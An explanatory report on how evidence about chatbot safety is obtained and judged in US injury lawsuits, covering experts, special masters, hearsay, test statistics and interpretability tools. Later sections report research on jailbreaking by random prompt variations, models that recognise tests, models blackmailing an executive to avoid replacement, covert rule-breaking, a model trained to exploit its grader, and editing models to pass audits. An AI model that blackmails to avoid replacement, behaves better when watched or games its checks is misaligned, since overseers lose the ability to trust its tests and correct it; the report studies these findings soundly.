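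Goodyear's G159 tyre shows what can happen when records produced in lawsuits stay secret. The Haeger family sued after one failed on their motorhome, and repeatedly asked for the company's test results. After they settled, their lawyer learned from a newspaper article that Goodyear had produced, in another suit, heat tests he had never seen. The tests indicated that the tyre became unusually hot at 55 to 65 miles an hour, as the Supreme Court recounted in *Goodyear v. Haeger* (2017). Protective orders and confidential settlements kept much of the evidence from the federal safety regulator for years. Goodyear recalled the tyre in 2022, after the regulator had linked its failures to eight deaths.

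Some states limit this kind of secrecy. Florida's Sunshine in Litigation Act bars courts from issuing orders that conceal a public hazard, and makes agreements to conceal one unenforceable. Florida is suing OpenAI in its own courts, where a judge may have to decide whether a chatbot is a public hazard under the act. Texas lets the public seek access to some discovery about health or safety even if it was never filed with the court. California, where most of the families have sued, restricts secret settlements mainly in cases of sexual misconduct, discrimination and elder abuse.

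## Who explains the technical evidence to the judge and jury?

A plaintiff who obtains red-team logs or a supervised session with the model still has to explain this evidence to the jury. In American courts, experts hired by the parties do most of the explaining. A judge can also appoint a neutral expert, and the company has to provide a witness who can speak for it.

| Who explains | Who chooses | Who pays | What the person can decide |
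|---|---|---|---|
| Party expert | One side | That side | Nothing; gives opinions |
| Court-appointed expert (Federal Rule of Evidence 706) | The judge | The parties, in shares the judge sets | Nothing; gives opinions and faces cross-examination |
| Special master (Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 53) | The judge | One or more parties, as the judge orders | Disputes the judge refers, subject to the judge's review |
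| Technical adviser | The judge | Usually the parties | Nothing; teaches the judge but gives no evidence |
| Corporate representative | The company | The company | Nothing; states what the company knows |

### Experts for each side

An expert may give opinions and rely on records the jury never sees. A chatbot case would probably need several experts, including someone who can test language models and a psychiatrist who can explain how the conversations affected the user. In federal court, each must first give the other side a written report of their opinions, the data behind them and their pay. The winner usually can't recover most of what it spent on experts. In California, a party that turns down a formal settlement offer and then does worse at trial may have to pay the other side's expert fees.

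Outside experts succeeded in the litigation over Toyota cars that accelerated without warning. Jean Bookout's 2005 Camry crashed in Oklahoma in 2007, injuring her and killing her passenger. NASA engineers had examined Toyota's electronics for the government and reported in 2011 that they had found no electronic fault likely to explain such incidents. But a team led by Michael Barr, a specialist in the software inside machines, spent about 18 months reading Toyota's source code in a guarded room. Barr told the jury that a single corrupted bit of memory could stop the software task controlling the throttle, and that Toyota's safety checks could miss the failure. Tests on real Camrys supported his testimony. In October 2013 the jury awarded $3 million in compensation and found that Toyota had acted with reckless disregard. The parties settled before the jury could consider punitive damages.

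Barr could not prove that this fault had occurred in Bookout's car, because it would have left no trace. The jury had to infer it from what the software could do and from other evidence, such as long skid marks that suggested she had been braking. That should encourage injury plaintiffs who can't explain why a model gave a particular answer. But nobody can read a language model's weights the way Barr could read Toyota's software, one instruction at a time, so an expert in a chatbot case would have to rely more on replaying the conversation.

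The Houston teachers' expert also had protected access to EVAAS, a program that scored teachers by their students' test results, but could not reproduce their ratings. In 2017 Magistrate Judge Stephen Smith let the teachers' main constitutional claim against their school district go to trial, largely because they had no meaningful way to check the scores. The district then settled and agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores they could not verify. The expert's failure helped the teachers because a public employer owes its staff a fair procedure. An injury plaintiff has to prove a defect or negligence, so an expert who couldn't reproduce the chatbot's behaviour would more likely weaken the plaintiff's case.

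### The judge's check on experts

Before an expert testifies in federal court, the other side can ask the judge to exclude the opinion under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence. The party offering the expert must show that, more likely than not:

- the expert's knowledge will help the judge or jury;
- the testimony rests on sufficient facts or data;
- it comes from reliable principles and methods;
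- the opinion applies those methods reliably to the case.

In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), a suit over birth defects that two families blamed on a drug, the Supreme Court listed factors for judging whether an expert's method is reliable. They include whether the method can be and has been tested, whether other scientists have reviewed it, its error rate, whether standards control its use, and whether specialists widely accept it. A judge doesn't have to use every factor. If the judge excludes an expert, the case can end before trial.

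The new fourth edition of the *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence*, a guide for federal judges, adds chapters on computer science and AI, according to the Federal Judicial Center, the judiciary's research and education agency. In the AI chapter, *Reference Guide on Artificial Intelligence*, Baker and Hobart (2025) wrote that they knew of no court that had applied the Daubert factors to AI. They advise judges to apply the factors to each AI application separately, and doubt that a single leading case could settle whether AI evidence is admissible.

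The chapter illustrates the value of outside review with a Stanford program that read chest X-rays for tuberculosis. Reviewers found that the program gave higher scores to images with edge marks showing that they came from a portable machine. Hospitals use portable machines for sicker patients, so the program was relying on the type of machine instead of signs of disease. Baker and Hobart doubt that a credible review is possible without access to the algorithm, its weights and its data.

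That passage would apply poorly to a plaintiff's expert who had only queried the model, though a company might quote it against one. The chapter is mostly about AI output that a party wants the court to believe, such as a facial-recognition match. An expert who replays a conversation and counts the dangerous answers needs the counting method to be reliable, but not the model. The passage would apply better to a lab that offered its own software's scores as proof of safety. Baker and Hobart are sceptical of claims that trade secrets prevent disclosure even to a court. They think a party that relies on an AI system's output should generally disclose the material information about it, under a protective order if necessary, or lose the right to use the output.

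Some states, including New York and Illinois, instead use the test from *Frye v. United States* (1923), which asks whether a scientific method is generally accepted in its field. California applies a version of this test to new scientific techniques and also requires judges to exclude speculative expert opinions. In the coordinated ChatGPT cases, a psychiatrist's conventional clinical opinion should therefore be easier to admit than an expert's claim to have found a sign of the user's distress inside the model. The judge would have to define the relevant field, and many researchers who study the insides of large models work for the companies that make them.

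The admissibility standard a court applies may not determine who gets access to the evidence. Cen and colleagues found that courts refused access to TrueAllele's source code in most proceedings, whichever standard applied. *Chubbs* and *Pickett* reached opposite results even though both courts used Frye-based standards.

### Neutral experts and special masters

Under Rule 706, a federal judge may appoint an expert whom both sides can question before and during trial. The expert must agree to serve, and the judge may tell the jury that the court appointed them. In 1996, a federal judge appointed four scientists in the litigation over silicone breast implants. Their report two years later found no convincing link between the implants and the diseases many plaintiffs blamed on them, and it badly damaged those claims. A neutral expert can spare a court from choosing between two hired ones, but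 a mistake by that expert is harder for either side to overcome. No judge appears to have appointed a Rule 706 expert in a lawsuit over a language model.

Special masters have had a larger role in AI litigation. Rule 53 lets a judge appoint one for pretrial matters that no available judge can handle effectively and in time. The judge normally reviews the master's factual findings afresh. Record companies suing Uncharted Labs, which makes the AI music generator Udio, could not agree with it on a protective order and rules for exchanging electronic records. In December 2024 a federal judge in New York appointed James Francis, a retired magistrate judge, as special master. The appointing judge wrote that the case needed more attention than the court could provide, according to *Special Master Appointed In Music Industry AI Copyright Suit* (Mealey's, 2024).

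Francis was to help negotiate the rules for electronic records, assist settlement talks and help the case move quickly. As Berman explains in *Court Appointed a Special Master to Negotiate ESI Protocol*, the order let Francis talk privately with each side's lawyers and hire help, but not resolve disputed questions of fact or law. The two sides split the fee of $950 an hour equally, so a hundred hours would cost each side $47,500, a minor expense for a record company but not for a bereaved family. Rule 53 lets the judge divide the fee unequally based on the parties' means and on who made the master necessary, so a family could ask that the company pay most of it.

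A special master can also investigate whether a company has withheld evidence. In *Waymo v. Uber*, a trade-secret suit over self-driving cars, special master John Cooper concluded in 2017 that Uber should have handed over a letter from a former employee's lawyer. The letter alleged that Uber staff had used disappearing messages to hide evidence. A judge could appoint a master for the same purpose in an injury case.

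The plaintiffs in litigation over Google's AI models asked for a special master and said Google had delayed its data by months. In September 2025, Magistrate Judge Susan van Keulen refused the request "for now" but expressed frustration with the "failure to communicate" by Google's lawyers (Atkins, 2025, *Google's 'Failure To Communicate' In AI Fight Irks IP Judge*). The plaintiffs considered the disputed metadata critical to identifying their works, according to *No Special Master, But Judge Will Hear AI Metadata Discovery Issue* (Mealey's, 2025).

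Google (2025) described the technical problems in a brief that favours its own side. It had put 19 datasets, about 1.5 petabytes, on its own servers for the plaintiffs' experts to search. One expert reported an outage that lasted a week. Google says it ended when an engineer talked the expert through resetting a laptop. Google also says the experts misunderstood how some files stored text. One of its own engineers also made a mistake while converting files to a more convenient format. She left out a field without knowing that it contained web addresses in one dataset. Google says this affected about 3% of the data and that the original files were available throughout.

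If a Google engineer could misread another team's files, an outside expert will need help with them too. Judge van Keulen ordered some limited practical assistance, and Google's engineers met the plaintiffs' experts twice soon after the hearing. *Magistrate Judge van Keulen denies Plaintiffs’ motion* (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, 2025) reports that in December she declined to make Google identify the plaintiffs' works, because the only way to do so was to examine datasets Google had already produced. A family with a limited budget could ask for similar meetings, such as regular calls with the engineer who ran the self-harm tests, which would cost far less than a special master.

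The parties can sometimes make the explanation unnecessary by agreeing on the facts. The district judge urged Google not to dispute that its training data contained the plaintiffs' works, and Google agreed for the purpose of deciding whether the case could proceed as a class action. A chatbot company could similarly admit how often a model failed a particular test, leaving the jury to decide whether that rate was acceptable.

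In a law journal article, Chang recommends special masters to give judges technical guidance in AI class actions. The coordinated ChatGPT suits aren't a class action, but they share technical questions, and dozens of plaintiffs could split the cost of a special master. However, a judge can delegate only some matters. In 1998 a federal appeals court ended law professor Lawrence Lessig's appointment as special master in the government's case against Microsoft because the judge had handed him the central issues without Microsoft's consent.

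A technical adviser has the more modest job of helping the judge understand the subject. In *Reilly v. United States* (1988), a federal appeals court upheld a judge's use of an economist to help calculate an injured child's damages. Advisers don't testify, so the parties may never learn which explanation persuaded the judge. A tutorial avoids that problem because both sides teach the judge in the same hearing. Judge William Alsup held one in *Waymo* on lidar, the laser sensors at issue in the case. A tutorial on how chatbots generate answers would be an inexpensive way to start the coordinated ChatGPT cases, though nothing said in it would count as evidence at trial.

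### The company's own witness

A company's engineers know its systems better than any outside expert, but they have no duty to explain them to the plaintiff's lawyers informally. The corporate-representative deposition is the main way to make the company explain its systems under oath. Federal rules let the plaintiff play a recording of the deposition at trial, even if the witness is available to testify in person.

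A deposition is useful only if the witness has prepared. OpenAI chose Vincent Monaco to testify about safeguards on ChatGPT's output in the New York copyright cases. In March 2026 Judge Wang found that Monaco "was not sufficiently or properly prepared". The judge also wrote, as quoted by ChatGPT Is Eating the World, that the objections by OpenAI's lawyers and the answers that followed had "impeded, delayed and frustrated the fair examination of OpenAI".

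The duty to prepare a witness is the same in a federal injury case, and California has a similar rule. But a company may have no single employee who understands every part of a large AI product. One team may train the model while others run the filters and store the logs. A plaintiff who asks for a witness on "safety" is likely to get vague answers. A better request would list the model version, the dates, the particular tests and the thresholds for safety flags. The company may then need to send several people, which the rules allow.

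### AI output without an expert

The rules are less clear when a party offers an AI system's output without an expert to vouch for it. For example, OpenAI used language models to grade ChatGPT's answers in its mental-health tests. If a product manager presented those grades for the company, perhaps nobody in the courtroom could say how often the grader was wrong. *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (Legal Theory Blog, 2026) reports a starker example from law professor Jeffrey Bellin, who says no rule squarely stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit.

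A committee of judges and lawyers drafted Federal Rule of Evidence 707 to close that gap. The rule would apply Rule 702's four requirements to AI output that would count as expert testimony if a person gave it. The public could comment from August 2025 to February 2026, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. The committee held two hearings and received more than 70 written comments (Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, *Meeting Agenda*, 2026).

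Judge Jesse Furman, who chairs the committee, wrote in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026) that a few commenters saw no problem to solve yet, while others, including the American Civil Liberties Union, said parties were already presenting AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases. Most commenters thought the draft's term "machine-generated" covered too much. In May 2026 the committee rewrote the rule but did not send it forward.

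The new draft covers only "artificial intelligence", requires advance notice, and normally requires an expert after all. A judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests, only in "exceptional circumstances". Under the draft's explanatory note, a judge should usually exclude a result if nobody can explain how the system reached it. A party could still get the result admitted by calling an expert who explained how the developers trained the system and pointed to studies showing a low error rate. The note also lists independent evaluators' access to the system as a factor for judges to consider, so a lab that wanted to use its own software's results in court would have a reason to allow that access.

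The rule may never take effect. In June the committee above Furman's left it for further study. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) put the earliest possible effective date more than three years away. Judiciary officials then planned an October symposium to consider whether the country needed the rule, according to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*. By early November they were "inching toward mothballing" the wider project, according to Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*. Bellin looks to the hearsay rule for a solution instead. Furman's committee thought the hearsay rule probably didn't apply, because its remedy is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine an AI process.

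Rule 707 would not affect much of the AI output in an injury case. A chatbot's replies are the conduct in dispute, and the plaintiff doesn't offer them as accurate. Safety flags are harder to classify. A family can use a flag to show that the company had a warning, even if the flag was wrong. But if the family uses the same flag to prove that the user was suicidal, the accuracy of the detector matters, and someone should have to explain it.

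The draft note also suggests that judges warn jurors not to assume that AI output is reliable. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's supreme court required a similar warning about COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending. Sentencing reports had to include a notice to judges that the program was proprietary, used data about groups and had not been validated on Wisconsin's population. Cen and colleagues object that the court recognised these risks but did not give defendants the access they needed to learn whether the risks had affected their scores. A jury that heard only a general warning about an AI grader would likewise be unable to tell whether the risks had affected the grades in evidence.

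### The shortage of independent experts

An expert needs enough experience with large models to be credible and must be independent of the companies that make them. Cen and colleagues describe such people as increasingly scarce because AI companies employ so many of the experts. Former lab employees may still hold shares, and university researchers may depend on company grants or free computing. These ties don't normally disqualify an expert, but the other side can ask about them in front of the jury. The defence could call the lab's head of evaluations, who may know the tests best, but jurors can discount testimony from the lab's own employee.

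Confidentiality agreements further reduce the supply of experts. A former employee who volunteers as a plaintiff's expert risks a lawsuit over the lab's secrets, even if the parties have dropped the template protective order's ban on such experts. Former employees can still testify as ordinary witnesses about meetings and test results they saw. Outside evaluators that depend on labs for early access to models may not want to testify against one.

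Expert fees are a greater burden in a single suit than in a group of suits. Suppose the technical experts cost $1 million. One family's lawyers would have to advance all of it and might not recover it, but if the 33 coordinated suits shared the work, the cost would be about $30,000 per suit. Sharing would also save scarce expert time. But every suit would then depend on the same experts' methods, so a ruling that excluded an expert could hurt every family.

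The computing needed to rerun tests may be cheaper than it sounds. Developers charge by the token, which is a word or part of a word. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, replaying a 50,000-token conversation 500 times would cost $250. Doing the same for 20 conversations on ten versions of the model would cost $50,000. Restoring a retired model with its old filters could cost more, because the company's engineers would have to help. It would cost still more for an expert to study the model's internal calculations or retrain it to see whether a safer version was possible. A judge could reasonably make the company provide the computers for that work, since it already has them.

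### Could AI models read the record?

AI could ease the shortage by doing some of the reading. Lawyers have used machine learning to sort documents for more than a decade. In the method Baker and Hobart describe, a lawyer labels a set of documents and the software learns to label the rest. Current language models could also search red-team logs for conversations like the plaintiff's, arrange staff messages into a timeline, or explain a piece of code in plain English for a lawyer who can't read it.

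Someone would first have to check what the model missed. Suppose it searches a large file, finds 8,000 relevant documents and rejects a million others. Reviewers then read 1,500 of the rejected ones, chosen at random, and find three that were relevant. That suggests the model missed about 2,000 documents in all and found roughly 80% of the relevant material. Because this estimate rests on only three documents, the true number missed could plausibly be anywhere from about 400 to 5,800. At the high end of that range, the model would have found only 58%. Even a model that finds most of the relevant documents could miss the most important memo, so lawyers should also search the file for the names of the people who approved the launch.

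They would also have to check what the model wrote. In 2025, two federal judges withdrew rulings that contained errors after their staff used AI tools. Every quotation and date in an AI summary should therefore link to the original record, and a person should check each one against it. The parties should also consider who made the tool. Few plaintiffs would want ChatGPT to summarise OpenAI's files, and OpenAI could object to a rival's model for similar reasons. Running two companies' models on the same records and comparing the results would help, although both might make the same mistake.

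A model used to review red-team logs might follow the instructions in a successful attack, or refuse to summarise the dangerous parts. Reviewers could test for this by planting a few documents with known contents among the logs. The model would also have to run on a system that met the protective order's security terms and did not keep the records for training.

Judges have begun to use generative AI in their own offices. *Insights from The Judicial Perspective on AI and Legal Technology* (Pemberton, 2026), an article for a company that sells AI tools to lawyers, reports on a panel of three judges who discussed this use and which responsibilities a judge should never delegate. If a judge privately asked a chatbot to explain an evaluation, the answer would be much like a technical adviser's lesson, but the parties would have no adviser to question. The judge could instead give both sides the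 prompt and the answer before ruling and let their experts correct any errors.

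## How much can test scores and interpretability findings prove?

An expert may rely on a red-team log that the jury never sees, but a family suing the company will usually want jurors to read it. The family's lawyers must then get the log admitted under the rules of evidence, which is easier when the company's opponent offers the record than when the company does.

### Getting a record in front of a jury

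The hearsay rule generally bars a party from using an out-of-court statement to prove that the statement is true, but it seldom keeps a company's own files from being used against it. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 801, a party can't object to its own statements as hearsay, and these include what employees said about matters within their jobs while they worked there. The Tumbler Ridge suits are in federal court, so the hearsay rule wouldn't exclude a safety engineer's message about failed tests.

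California's rule is narrower because the company must have authorised the speaker to make statements on the subject for it. In *O'Mary v. Mitsubishi Electronics* (1997), a state appeals court looked at how senior the speakers were. A vice-president's launch memo should qualify, but a junior engineer's Slack message might not. The family could still offer the message to prove that the company had notice of a problem, because that use doesn't depend on whether the engineer was right.

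A lab that wants to show jurors its own good scores usually has to use the business records exception to the hearsay rule. The exception covers records that staff made around the time of the events, as a regular practice of the business, unless something suggests the records are untrustworthy. Routine evaluations before a release fit it well, but a test that the lab ran because a family had sued fits badly. In *Palmer v. Hoffman* (1943), the Supreme Court refused to let a railway use its own record of an interview with a train driver after a crash, because a railway's business is running trains, not preparing for lawsuits.

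An outside evaluator's report counts as the lab's own statement only if the lab adopted it, for instance by presenting the findings as its own view in a system card. Automated safety flags don't raise a hearsay problem. In *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015), the federal appeals court that covers California held that a map marker placed by Google Earth's software was not hearsay, because no person had made the assertion. California's supreme court reasoned similarly about red-light cameras in *People v. Goldsmith* (2014).

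The party offering a record must also authenticate it by producing enough evidence for a jury to find that the record is what the party says it is. A plaintiff can usually do this by showing that the company produced the document from its own files. For a model or a dataset, a qualified person can certify that the file's hash matches the original's.

Judges can still exclude relevant evidence if the danger of unfair prejudice, confusion or wasted time substantially outweighs its value as proof. In a case about a user's suicide, a judge would probably exclude a log of a tester getting bomb-making instructions from the model, since it might anger jurors without helping them decide the case. The model's conversations with other suicidal users are more relevant. Courts in product cases commonly require other incidents to be substantially similar if the plaintiff offers them to prove a defect,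 but accept less similarity if they are offered only to prove that the company had notice of the danger.

Numbers can also mislead a jury. In *People v. Collins* (1968), California's supreme court reversed a robbery conviction because the prosecutor had multiplied made-up probabilities to reach odds of one in 12 million. A lab's test scores come from real tests, but jurors could still easily infer too much from them.

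### No failures in 1,000 tests

Suppose, for illustration, that a lab tested its chatbot on 1,000 conversations in which a user mentions suicide and found no dangerous answers. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of 1,000 safe answers is (1 − *p*)^1000. With a failure rate of 0.3%, that chance is about 5%. Statisticians would therefore call 0.3% the upper limit of the failure rate at 95% confidence. A common shortcut, the rule of three, gets the same limit by dividing three by the number of tests.

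If users have 10 million similar conversations, a failure rate of 0.3% would mean 30,000 dangerous answers. The test cannot rule out that many, but the true rate could be zero. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million, the lab would need about three million tests without a failure.

Even the 0.3% limit holds only if the lab drew the 1,000 conversations at random from the kind at issue, each was an independent test, and the grader caught every failure. The lab might instead have written 50 scenarios and reworded each 20 times. If the rewordings of a scenario nearly always pass or fail together, the lab has closer to 50 tests than 1,000, and the upper limit rises to about 6%. If the tests were independent but the grader missed half the dangerous answers, the limit would double to 0.6%.

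Red-team testers break the first assumption on purpose. They look for failures and refine the approaches that work, so their success rate depends on their skill and patience. Hughes and colleagues, in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024), got harmful answers from GPT-4o for 89% of a set of dangerous requests by trying up to 10,000 random variations of each one. That figure is almost no evidence of how often ordinary users get a harmful answer. A red-team rate can also be too low, for example if no tester imitated a lonely teenager who talks to the chatbot every night for months.

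A red-team log can therefore prove that a failure was possible and that the company knew of it, but not how common it was.

### Replaying one conversation

An expert can test whether a missing safeguard mattered to one user by replaying that user's conversation on the preserved model. This is more direct than relying on the chatbot's overall failure rate, which doesn't settle the question. In another invented example, the expert runs the conversation 500 times as it happened and 500 times with the safeguard added. Adding the safeguard reduces the number of harmful replies from 150 (30%) to 10 (2%).

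The relative risk, RR, is 30% ÷ 2% = 15. The share of harmful replies that the safeguard would have prevented is (RR − 1) ÷ RR, or 14 ÷ 15, which is 93%. Counting gives the same result, since the safeguard removed 140 of the 150 harmful replies. The figure is exact only if the safeguard never turns a safe reply into a harmful one. If it sometimes does, it must have prevented more than 93% of the original harmful replies to reach the same total.

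Courts know this formula from cases about drugs and chemicals. A relative risk above 2 gives a share above 50%, which matches the civil standard of "more likely than not". When *Daubert* returned to the federal appeals court for California in 1995, the judges required the families' statistics to show that the drug more than doubled the risk of birth defects.

Fewer replays make the result less certain. With 500 runs on each side, the 95% range, counting only chance variation, is roughly 88% to 96%. With 50 runs on each side, and 15 harmful replies on one side against one on the other, the estimate is still 93%, but the range starts at about 51%. If a judge limits the expert to 50 runs to save money, the family may therefore have a result whose lower bound barely meets the civil standard.

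The expert also has to make several assumptions about the reconstruction:

- the weights, system prompt, filters, settings and stored memories match those of the original conversation;
- nothing differs between the two sets of runs except the safeguard;
- the grader applies the same definition of "harmful" to both sets, preferably without knowing which is which;
- the conversation would have reached the same point if the safeguard had been there from the start.

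The last of these is the hardest to defend. A safeguard might have changed the chatbot's replies weeks earlier, and the user would then have written different messages. The expert can replay the conversation from several earlier points, but once the replies change, someone has to make up the user's later messages.

Preventing a harmful reply also doesn't necessarily prevent an injury. Suppose 3 in 1,000 people who get such a reply hurt themselves soon afterwards, compared with 2 in 1,000 similar people who get a safe one. The relative risk is then 1.5, so the reply accounts for a third of the injuries in the first group. Multiplying 93% by a third gives a 31% chance that the safeguard would have prevented the injury, well short of "more likely than not". An experiment to find the real numbers would be unethical, and comparing past users would be unreliable because those who got harmful replies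 may have been in more danger to begin with.

The family's best evidence on this link will often be in the chat. If the user followed the chatbot's instructions within the hour, or wrote that its answer had decided the matter, the jury has evidence about that particular person, which a population average can't provide. In California, jurors also consider whether the company's conduct was a "substantial factor" in the harm, a test that leaves them some room for judgement.

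### Why a score may not match real use

A test result describes one version of a product under one set of conditions. In *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025), Laban and colleagues gave 15 models the same tasks either in one complete message or spread over several messages. Average performance across six kinds of task was 39% lower when the instructions were spread out. The study used tasks such as writing code rather than safety tests, but its result fits OpenAI's finding that GPT-4o did much worse on self-harm tests when the conversation had several turns. A jury should therefore hear how long the tested conversations were before it hears the score.

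Cen and colleagues similarly point out that a model can perform very differently when its users differ from the people in the validation study. A good average score is therefore a poor substitute for a test on cases like the plaintiff's. A chatbot that handles adults' questions about suicide well may still fail with a 14-year-old who writes in slang.

Graders also add errors to test scores. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, October 2025) reports that clinicians who judged the same answers agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time. Their judgments are therefore an imperfect standard for checking an automated grader.

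A grader's small error rates matter most when failures are rare. If a chatbot gives a dangerous answer in 1% of 10,000 conversations, and a grader misses a tenth of those answers and wrongly flags 2% of the safe ones, it flags 90 dangerous answers and 198 safe ones. The measured failure rate is therefore 2.9%, almost three times the true rate, and more than two-thirds of the flagged answers are safe. An expert can correct for this by having people regrade a random sample of both the flagged and the unflagged answers.

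### Choosing which result to report

A company that runs many tests can publish only the best result. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) found that Meta had privately tried 27 versions of its models on Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models by users' votes, before it released Llama 4. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a lab has five versions of a chatbot that each fail 1% of the time, and tests each version on 100 prompts. There is about a 90% chance that at least one version will get a perfect score. The lab could truthfully report that score, even though that version is no safer than the others.

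A company could also alter the model itself. Chou and colleagues describe "hard manipulation", in which someone edits a trained model's parameters to change one chosen prediction while keeping the other scored predictions the same. They prove this is possible if, roughly, the model has at least as many editable parameters as scored cases. In experiments on four datasets about credit, income and reoffending, they could reverse the decision for every person in the scored group except one, with hardly any effect on the model's overall accuracy. They could also reverse a model's estimate of how climate change affects wildfires, the kind of figure a court might hear in a suit against an oil company.

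They tested models that produce a single score, not chatbots. But a large language model has far more parameters than any test has questions, and a lab could fine-tune the "preserved" model to answer the plaintiff's logged conversation safely. An expert who could only send it prompts would probably not notice. Chou and colleagues found that an auditor with the training code and data would detect the edit. In a lawsuit about a chatbot, comparing the model file's hash with one recorded at release would be cheaper.

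Requiring several performance measures instead of one reduced the room for choosing a convenient model but didn't remove it. A published score is therefore weak evidence on its own when the company was free to choose it, though none of this proves that labs manipulate their safety results.

### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave better in a test than in use, without anyone at the company intending it. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues asked models to tell test transcripts from real ones, using 1,000 examples from 61 datasets. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92.

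Test scores are weaker evidence of how a model will behave in use if it acts differently when it recognises a test. In Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), models could blackmail a fictional executive who planned to replace them. Claude Opus 4 did so in 55.1% of the runs where it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of the runs where it wrote that it was in a test. The two groups of runs may have differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't prove that recognising the test made the model blackmail less often.

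In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), OpenAI and the evaluation company Apollo Research concluded that some of a model's improvement on safety tests might reflect its recognition of the test. They trained OpenAI's o3 model not to break rules covertly, and the rate of such behaviour in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. The trained model also mentioned more often that it was being tested. When the researchers added such remarks to its written reasoning, the rate of covert behaviour fell, and when they removed them, it rose.

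By early 2026 the problem was serious enough to stop an evaluation. According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Apollo found no egregious misbehaviour in preliminary tests. But the model remarked so often that it was being tested that Apollo didn't think the results were good evidence either way, and it gave no formal assessment.

Most of this research is about agents that might deceive or sabotage, so it bears most directly on suits over autonomous agents. It is less clear that a chatbot treats a suicidal user differently if the message looks like a test. Replaying real conversations reduces the problem because the messages are less likely to look like a test. A plaintiff can also ask the company to search its test transcripts for the model's remarks about being tested, and to report the failure rate separately for conversations with and without such remarks.

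### Probes

Test results don't show why the model gave a dangerous answer. Cen and colleagues note that many explanations can fit the same outputs, and that only some of them matter for liability. A reply that encouraged suicide might result from training that rewarded agreeable answers, a faulty memory feature or chance. Interpretability researchers try to narrow down the explanations by examining the model's activations, the thousands of numbers that each of its layers computes for every token.

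A probe is the simplest method. Researchers label texts, for example by whether the writer is suicidal. They run the texts through the model, record the activations at one layer, and fit a formula that multiplies each activation by a coefficient and adds up the results. If the total separates the two groups on new texts, that layer contains information about whether the writer is suicidal.

In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues built a probe for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B that caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers in their tests while wrongly flagging 1% of ordinary chats. They still considered it insufficient as a defence against deception, partly because they had tested it in only a few kinds of situation.

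A 1% false-alarm rate can also produce mostly false alarms when the problem is rare. Suppose a probe with that rate catches 95% of suicidal users, and that 0.15% of users are suicidal, in line with OpenAI's estimate of the share whose conversations show signs of it in a given week. Among 100,000 users, the probe would correctly flag about 142 and wrongly flag nearly 1,000, so about seven in eight alarms would be false. A company could reasonably say that it would not call the police on such an alarm, but a false alarm would do little harm if the response were only to show a crisis line.

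A successful probe doesn't prove that the model used the information when it chose its reply, since the activations could contain a sign of the user's distress that has no effect on the answer. This hardly matters for a claim about safer design, because the plaintiff needs to show only that the company could have built a working detector. But it is a serious problem if the expert wants to tell the jury that the model "knew" the user was suicidal.

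### Sparse-autoencoder features

Researchers need to know what they are looking for before they can train a probe. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller program that searches for concepts without labels. It learns to rebuild each list of activations from a large dictionary of patterns, called features, using only a few at a time:

activations ≈ baseline + (strength₁ × feature₁) + (strength₂ × feature₂) + …

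Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises using many features. Researchers then read the texts that activate a feature most strongly and give it a name, such as "flattery" or "self-harm".

Sparse autoencoders have helped people find faults they didn't know about. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers, then asked four teams to discover what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded, using sparse autoencoders among other tools. The fourth, which could only prompt the model, failed. This is good evidence for giving a plaintiff's expert more than query access. But the researchers had planted the fault, so they could check whether the teams were right, which nobody will be able to do in a lawsuit.

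Other results are reasons for caution about presenting a feature's name to a jury. Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on the same model and data, changing only the random starting point, and found that just 30% of the features matched. Heap and colleagues (2025) applied the method to models with random weights, which had learned nothing, and the resulting features scored about as well on standard measures of interpretability as those from trained models. Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported in March 2025 that ordinary probes detected harmful requests better than sparse autoencoders did, and said it would give the method lower priority.

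A defence lawyer could challenge the expert on whether the feature would appear again if the expert repeated the training, and whether someone else would have given it the same name.

### Steering and attribution graphs

Steering tests whether a pattern in a model's activations affects its answers. Researchers use a probe or an autoencoder to find a direction in the activations, add or subtract a multiple of it while the model writes, and compare the answers. For its 2025 system card on Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic suppressed patterns linked to recognising a test, and in some cases the model then misbehaved more. Steering gives stronger evidence of cause than a probe can, because the researchers change one thing and observe the result.

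However, strong steering may disturb much else in the model, and the same steering may work on one prompt and fail on another. *AxBench* (2025), a comparison by Wu and colleagues, found that instructing a model in its prompt controlled its behaviour better than any of the steering methods they tried. An expert who steers a model away from harmful answers has shown that it can be done in a laboratory, but not that the company had a practical safeguard available. A short instruction in the system prompt that had the same effect would be better evidence of a practical safeguard.

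Attribution graphs are meant to give the fullest explanation by diagramming the steps from a prompt to an answer. Researchers build a substitute for the model in which readable features replace part of the original calculation. They run one prompt through it, work out how much each feature contributed to later features and to the next word, and remove the weak connections. They then check the diagram by suppressing or swapping features in the original model.

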